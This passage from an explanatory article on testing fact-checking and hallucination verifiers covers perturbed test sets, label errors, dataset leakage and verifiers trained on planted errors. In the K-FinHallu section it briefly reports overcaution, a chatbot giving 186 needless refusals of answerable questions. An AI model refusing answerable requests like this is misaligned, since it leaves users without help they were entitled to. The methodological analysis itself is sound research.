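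The models' written reasoning also fits poorly with a pure shortcut. Another language model scored it from 0, for checking only the prominent constraint, to 100, for full checking. Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning averaged 65.1 when it wrongly accepted a hidden-error claim, which is closer to full checking than to the shortcut, and 91.4 when it was right. These scores are rough, since they agreed only moderately with a person's (a rank correlation of about 0.47). One of the four criteria also penalises noticing a gap and accepting the claim anyway, so scores for wrong verdicts are partly lower by definition.

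The study therefore shows that several models accept more false claims when the error is hard to notice. It gives some support to early stopping as a cause, but at least as much to difficulty in combining facts.

### Memory against evidence

To test the influence of memory, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked seven models for a verdict on each claim several times before showing them any evidence. They counted an answer as confident if it was the same every time.

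They then created two kinds of conflict. When a model's belief was right, it received false evidence that GPT-4o had made by altering the real evidence. When its belief was wrong, it received the real evidence. Here are five of the models' results for confident beliefs:

| Model | Kept a correct belief despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong belief given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
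| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

A verifier that relied entirely on memory would score 100% and 0%, and one that relied entirely on the evidence would score the reverse. Sun and colleagues count keeping a correct belief as a success, which makes sense if the goal is to find the truth but not if it is to judge by the evidence supplied.

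The last column matters most for the question of surface matching. When these models were confident in a wrong belief and were given accurate evidence against it, they kept the wrong verdict 56% to 75% of the time. A tester who saw only the final verdicts might attribute these errors to the wording of the claim. Confidence seems to make a difference, since DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67.0% of the wrong beliefs it had been unsure about. But those were different claims, and they may have had clearer evidence.

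Memory can't be the whole explanation either. Llama 3 8B changed 70% of its confident correct answers when given false evidence, but only 31% of its confident wrong answers when given true evidence. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to contradict the claim, whereas real evidence is often less direct. Another is that the claims a model gets wrong tend to be harder. The test would be more informative if the true and false evidence were equally explicit.

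### Earlier reasoning against evidence

A model that reasons before answering can also stick to its earlier conclusion. Li, Shi and Li (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using questions instead of claims. For each question, they made two versions of the evidence that supported different answers, and had a model write out its reasoning from one version. Then they replaced the evidence with the other version and asked for the answer.

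They asked in two ways. In one, the model continued from its own earlier reasoning. In the other, it received a new request that contained the question, the same reasoning and then the current evidence. Here is how often the answer followed the current evidence on HotpotQA, the collection of two-page questions:

| Model | Continuing its reasoning | New request |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% |
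| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% |

The question, the evidence and the old reasoning were the same in both columns, so the wording of the question can't explain the difference. For two of the three models, most of the difference came from the new request putting the evidence last. Having a model reason again from the current evidence solved the problem in most cases, but telling it to verify its earlier reasoning didn't.

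Nobody has shown that verdicts on claims behave in the same way, but if a verifier judges the seed claim and the perturbed claim in one conversation, its reasoning about the seed claim may carry over. An unchanged verdict would then look like surface matching when it was caused by the order of the test. A tester can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each claim.

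## Building a perturbed test set and checking that it is sound

This kind of order effect is a fault in the test, not in the verifier. Most such faults arise earlier, when someone builds the test set. Three collections show how builders try to prevent them. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in human-written peer reviews of machine-learning papers. In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) planted them in simulated conversations with a Korean financial chatbot. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) worked with answers that a chatbot bases on the output of other software, such as a colour converter.

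### The steps in order

1. Choose seed claims and confirm their verdicts, because a wrong seed verdict passes to every variant. Cho and colleagues discarded about a quarter of their test conversations before planting any errors. Lin and colleagues kept only reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, which sums up the reviews of a paper. Agreement makes a review more credible but doesn't prove its details.
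2. Check which edits apply. A generator told to change the number in a claim that has none will produce nonsense or invent a number. Lin and colleagues first checked whether a sentence could take a broad type of error, then whether a specific version would suit it.
3. Make one edit at a time. If the year and the director of The Nice Guys both change, a rejection doesn't show which change the verifier noticed. A single edit also marks exactly where the error is, so nobody has to annotate the place separately.
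4. Filter out failed edits. Lin and colleagues discarded any sentence that a language model judged equivalent to the original, since an edit that changes nothing shouldn't count as an error.
5. Label the edited claim again from the evidence. A sentence can differ in meaning from a true one and still be true, which an equivalence filter won't catch. The swapped questions with no answer in Freebase show how common label problems can be.
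6. Have people audit the labels. The models that write, filter and label the items may share a blind spot.
7. Pair each item with a control, such as a paraphrase of the seed claim by the same generator. Without controls, a verifier can pass by rejecting every claim, or every claim that looks edited.
8. Keep all variants of a seed in one split, meaning either the training part or the test part. Otherwise a verifier trained on the supported 2016 claim can reject the 2013 version from memory. Ivanov and colleagues removed every training example whose source dialogue also appeared in the test part. Cho and colleagues went further and took their training and test documents from different institutions.

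A filter that depends on the model under test can also make scores harder to compare, because different models may face different items. Sun and colleagues, for example, dropped items on which a model declined to answer. This suited their purpose, which was to study conflicts with the model's existing beliefs.

### Wrong labels

Ten people each checked 50 random items from ToolHACE. They agreed with the label on 97% of both the error-free answers and the answers that left something out, 96% of contradictions, 93% of unsupported additions, and 90% of offers to do something that no available tool could do. These rates are similar to RefusalBench's and far above the rate for ReFACT's entity replacements. For additions and omissions, most of the disagreements in ToolHACE were about the type of error, which matters less when testing a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers.

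Three language models also checked ToolHACE's test items, and an item stayed if at least two of them approved it. Ivanov and colleagues report that the three models rejected 0.3%, 3.2% and 4% of the items, and that 90.6% of the items stayed. Because removing an item took two rejections, those rates can explain the loss of at most 3.75% of the items, but 9.4% were lost. Either one of the figures is wrong or something else removed the rest.

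Wrong labels lower scores and also make verifiers look more alike. Suppose a share ε of the labels in a two-verdict test is wrong, and a verifier has the same true accuracy, a, on all items. Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

The second term counts the mislabelled items that a verifier misjudges, since these are scored as correct. If 10% of the labels are wrong, verifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.

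Testers can find bad labels by checking the items that every strong verifier gets wrong. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a 2022 study called TRUE found annotation errors in 35 of the 80 items that its three best verifiers had all misjudged. But correcting only those items will inflate the three verifiers' scores, because wrong labels that match their mistakes will remain. Estimating the overall rate of label errors still requires a random sample.

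Correcting bad labels is better than just counting them. In K-FinHallu, people reviewed every planted error in the test set and revised it where necessary. For the training set, a language model rated the errors and a program discarded those with low ratings. In a sample of 40 conversations, two people agreed 85% of the time on whether an error was of the intended type, while a person and the model agreed 77% of the time. The training labels are therefore probably less reliable than the test labels.

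### Clues left by the construction

Correct labels don't help if a verifier can guess them without checking anything. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six common hallucination datasets and found that four of them put both the correct answer and the false one in the prompt. They measured the leak with a baseline that only compares the wording of the two answers, with more weight on rare words. Here is its area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.50:

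| Dataset | Subject | Both answers in the prompt | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | General questions | Yes | 0.98 |
| Legal | Court cases | Yes | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Medicine | Yes | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Yes | 0.69 |
| HaluBench | Several fields | No | about 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | News and questions | No | about 0.50 |

They then tested 22 detectors, most of which look for signs of hallucination inside the language model. On the four leaking datasets, the methods that exploited the leak scored 0.85 to 1.00, but fell to near chance once the leak was gone. On RAGTruth, where models answered normally and experts marked the errors, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

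RAGTruth's results don't apply to verifiers that compare an answer with its source, because most of these detectors don't make that comparison. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, lists HaluBench among the datasets whose false answers a language model wrote on request, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat its answers as freely generated. If Marín is right, the two trained detectors that scored about 0.91 on HaluBench may have responded to signs of the request.

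Part of the leak comes from how researchers present the data. TruthfulQA is a collection of questions with true and false answers. Testers can show one answer at a time to prevent direct comparison, but other clues remain. Marín points out that the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and a simple classifier given no evidence scored 0.73 on them.

The usual way to control for length is to match it between true and false items. Marín kept the true and false answers in his own test within 20% of each other in length, and they averaged 55.6 and 57.3 words respectively. Matching length doesn't remove differences in tone or vocabulary, so a claim-only baseline is still worth running.

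In Ivanov and colleagues' first version, unsupported additions made answers longer and omissions made them shorter. To fix this, they kept each of these answers word for word and changed the evidence or the user's request instead. For an answer with an unsupported addition, they added the missing support to the tool's output, which made the same answer correct. The answer then appears once with each label, as in the symmetric test set built from FEVER claims, so neither its length nor its wording predicts the label.

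They also found that the phrase "Would you like" gave the label away, because it began the offer in 99.0% of the answers that offered an impossible action. They replaced the phrase, added similar offers to correct answers, and supplied the tools needed to carry those offers out. They also converted curly quotation marks and unusual hyphens to plain characters throughout, which removes another possible sign that a model edited the text.

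### The generator's habits

Different models tend to plant different kinds of errors, so Cho and colleagues used two generators, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same test conversations. The table shows the share of planted errors that five verifiers caught. An off-question answer doesn't address what the user asked.

| Verifier | Contradictions, by GPT-4o | Contradictions, by Gemini | Off-question, by GPT-4o | Off-question, by Gemini |
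|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 85% | 82% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 93% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 87% | 93% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 72% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 73% | 68% | 22% |

The choice of generator made little difference to contradictions but a lot to off-question answers. GPT-4o's off-question answers were usually off topic, which is easy to spot, while Gemini's used a nearby fact from the same document. For a question about when monitoring of a rule change would begin, for example, Gemini's altered answer gave the date the rule took effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better at detecting its own errors than those generated by GPT-4o.

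Cho and colleagues describe the gaps for most other types as modest, within about 10 points, but some were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 82% of the unsupported additions written by GPT-4o and 59% of those written by Gemini. Chance could explain much of a gap that size. GPT-5's detection rate also differed by 16 points between the two halves, 90% against 74%, on items where neither model had written the error because the builders had replaced the evidence with irrelevant passages, and there were only 39 of these items in all. The off-question gap is harder to attribute to chance, since GPT-5 caught about 33 of 40 in one half and 15 of 37 in the other.

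The choice of generator can also change a ranking. Averaged over the five types of error, GPT-5 caught 85% of GPT-4o's errors, one point more than GPT-4o did. On Gemini's errors it caught 70%, ten points fewer. (GPT-5 is still the better verifier on the whole test, because it rejects far fewer correct answers.)

Lin and colleagues found much less difference. They trained verifiers on errors planted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors planted by Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The F1 score for detection changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The verifiers therefore did not rely heavily on patterns specific to Qwen, but they may have relied on patterns that all three models share. People wrote the error-free sentences in HalluPeer and models wrote the altered ones, so a verifier could do well just by recognising model-written text.

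### Planted errors and spontaneous ones

A verifier in use has to catch errors that nobody planted. The builders of BUMP, a 2023 collection, worried that machine-made errors were unnatural, so they had people write one error into each of 889 news summaries. The reason, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* recounts, was that model-written errors differed systematically from human ones. The models of that time were weaker, though, and errors people invent may not resemble those a model makes by accident.

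In 2026, Marín compared false answers from three sources. One non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same questions. The third source was HaluEval, whose false answers came from ChatGPT. Marín's detector converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then checks whether the correct answer is closer to the question than the false one. Four versions were right on 88% to 97% of the HaluEval pairs, 69% to 78% of the pairs with human answers and 73% to 76% of the pairs with Claude's.

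Marín concludes that a high score on HaluEval mostly reflects traces of the instruction to write something false. His own results count against this, because Claude's errors came from the same kind of instruction and were about as hard to detect as the human ones. A likelier cause is that HaluEval's true and false answers differ far more from each other in content and wording. The four versions of the detector ranked in the same order on HaluEval and on the human errors, apart from a tie for last place. This is weak evidence that rankings carry over, since most of the differences were within the margin of error, one person supplied all the human errors and the detector doesn't use evidence.

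Lin and colleagues tested this more directly. Annotators found 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, and a Qwen3-32B verifier trained only on planted errors caught all 20. People wrote these reviews, so the verifier can't have relied only on recognising machine-written text. But it also flagged 22.1% of the material without errors. If that rate is per review, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated claim in the paper under review.

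The mix of errors can differ too. Cho and colleagues had experts examine errors from a financial chatbot in real use and confirmed 224 hallucinations. The first column is calculated from their test data.

| Type of error | Planted in the test set | Found in the real chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source or earlier conversation | 39% | 20% |
| Adds something unsupported | 19% | 37% |
| Answers a different question | 19% | 9% |
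| Refuses although the answer is available | 13% | 5% |
| Answers although the source doesn't | 10% | 29% |

A tester can correct for this by weighting each type by how often it occurs in practice. When GPT-5 had to name the type of each error, it noticed 82% of the planted errors. Weighting by the chatbot's proportions leaves the figure at 82%, because GPT-5's weaker results on unsupported additions and stronger results on answers without a source cancel out. A tester can't tell from the weighting whether a planted error of a given type is as hard to detect as a real one.

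Collecting only spontaneous errors can leave too few of some types to compare verifiers on each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 808 answers to K-FinHallu's questions, and another model identified 282 hallucinations in them. GPT-4o produced 214 of these, including 186 needless refusals. Only 35 of the 282 were contradictions, additions or off-question answers. Planting errors provides more examples of these types, and a smaller set of real errors can be used to check whether the results hold.

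### Five versions of one answer

Most of these tests measure whether a verifier detects an error, but some measure whether its score falls as errors accumulate. GO FIGURE, from 2021, inserted varying numbers of errors into summaries and checked ten scoring methods. ROUGE, which counts shared words, sometimes gave the more corrupted summary a higher score. AdvFact, from the same year, used 24 sets of altered text to test six verifiers but didn't rank the errors by severity. The FBI benchmark of 2024 altered 2,400 answers in 22 ways. On average, language models acting as judges missed the loss of quality in more than half of the cases, though they did better when given a reference answer.

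*Can We Trust the Judges?* combines these ideas. Its preprint is from 2026, but the experiments were part of a 2025 workshop paper. The procedure makes five versions of a reference answer:

1. A language model paraphrases the answer. This faithful version is A0.
2. A parser marks phrases that carry facts, leaving out the subject of the sentence and anything that shares a word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
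4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts.
5. A language model falsifies one group at a time. Each version keeps the earlier errors and adds more, up to A4.

In one example about American independence, A1 changes the date from July 4 to August 5, A2 also changes the year from 1776 to 1781, and by A4 the claim is that the colonies escaped Spanish rule.

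To check the quality of the edits, the researchers had an expert write versions at the same five levels for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the resulting 100 pairs without knowing which version was the expert's, and chose the one that better fitted its intended level. They had no clear preference in 85% of the pairs, or in 82.5% of the 80 pairs left after excluding the faithful versions, where a tie is least surprising. The program's average score was 0.125 on a scale from −1 (expert better) to +1 (program better). The lower bound was 0.025, above the researchers' acceptable minimum of −0.1.

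This is reasonable evidence that the program's edits are no worse than the expert's, but the ties don't prove they are equally good. The evaluators agreed only slightly more than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.113, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they may have found it hard to tell which edits fitted a level. Some edits also do little damage. One A1 answer changes "a total of 264 times" to "approximately 264 times", which is vaguer but still true.

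The main experiment used 100 questions from Google searches, or 500 answers. The researchers measured how well each method ranked the five versions with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the version with more errors gets the higher score, and D is the number in which it gets the lower score. Five versions make ten pairs. A method that puts every pair in the right order has a τ of −1, and one that gets a single pair wrong has a τ of (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8.

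| How the method works | Model | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the answer into facts | Gemma 3 12B with an entailment model | −0.96 |
| Splits the answer into facts | GPT-4o mini (RAGAS) | −0.95 |
| Splits the answer into facts | Llama 3.3 70B with an entailment model | −0.94 |
| Judges the whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
| Judges the whole answer | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 |
| Judges the whole answer | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 |
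| Judges the whole answer | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 |
| Judges the whole answer | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 |
| Judges the whole answer | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 |

RAGAS, a widely used software package, splits both the answer and the reference into atomic facts and compares them. All three methods that split the answer tracked the damage better than any of the judges. The method mattered more than the size of the model. In the fairest comparison, Llama 3.3 70B did better when it only split the text and left a small entailment model to compare the facts than when it acted as a judge.

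However, the test's design favours splitting. Each level adds more false facts, so the scores from a method that counts false facts will follow the levels. A judge that scores by severity might reasonably give the same score to an answer with one wrong date and an answer with two. The judges also had to give whole-number scores from 1 to 5, which left little room to separate versions that differ slightly. The errors are in separate facts, so the test seldom exposes splitting's weakness with shared names and the order of events. None of the judges was a leading commercial model, even by the standards of 2025.

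The test also has no control for additions that don't change the facts. The researchers cite a finding that appending an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores of MiniCheck and a similar verifier. A method could rank all five versions correctly and still give a claim a higher score when such a phrase is added.

### Training a verifier on planted errors

The same procedure can produce training data, which saves paying people to label thousands of real errors. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) used a program to rewrite chatbot responses into faithful and hallucinated versions. T5-base, a small model, was trained on these versions and was faster and more accurate than the best detectors without such training. MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model also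 trained on synthetic errors, matched GPT-4 on a standard collection at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

Newer results are similar. In HalluPeer, a trained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.81 on single sentences, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.2 without training. In K-FinHallu, a trained Qwen3-8B classified 89.6% of answers correctly, while GPT-5 classified 85.5% correctly. The Qwen model had learned to first state whether the evidence could answer the question, then give its verdict. Without that first step, it scored 82.2%.

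The risk is that a verifier learns to detect the edit and not the error. In ordinary training data of this kind, every false text has been through a generator and many true ones haven't, so the two skills earn the same score. Four kinds of text separate them:

| Text | A verifier that detects errors | A verifier that detects edits |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful original | Accepts | Accepts |
| Faithful rewrite by the generator | Accepts | Rejects |
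| Planted error | Rejects | Rejects |
| Spontaneous error | Rejects | Accepts |

A test made only of faithful originals and planted errors can't distinguish a verifier that detects errors from one that detects signs of editing. Zhang and colleagues' method reduces the risk of training the second kind because both classes in their training data are rewrites. Training on both correct and incorrect edits to numbers had a similar benefit, though the tuned model then did worse when the evidence changed instead of the claim.

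GPT-4o generated all the training errors in K-FinHallu, while Gemini generated half of the planted test errors. Comparing the trained model's results on the two halves of the test errors would show how much of its gain depends on patterns specific to GPT-4o's errors.
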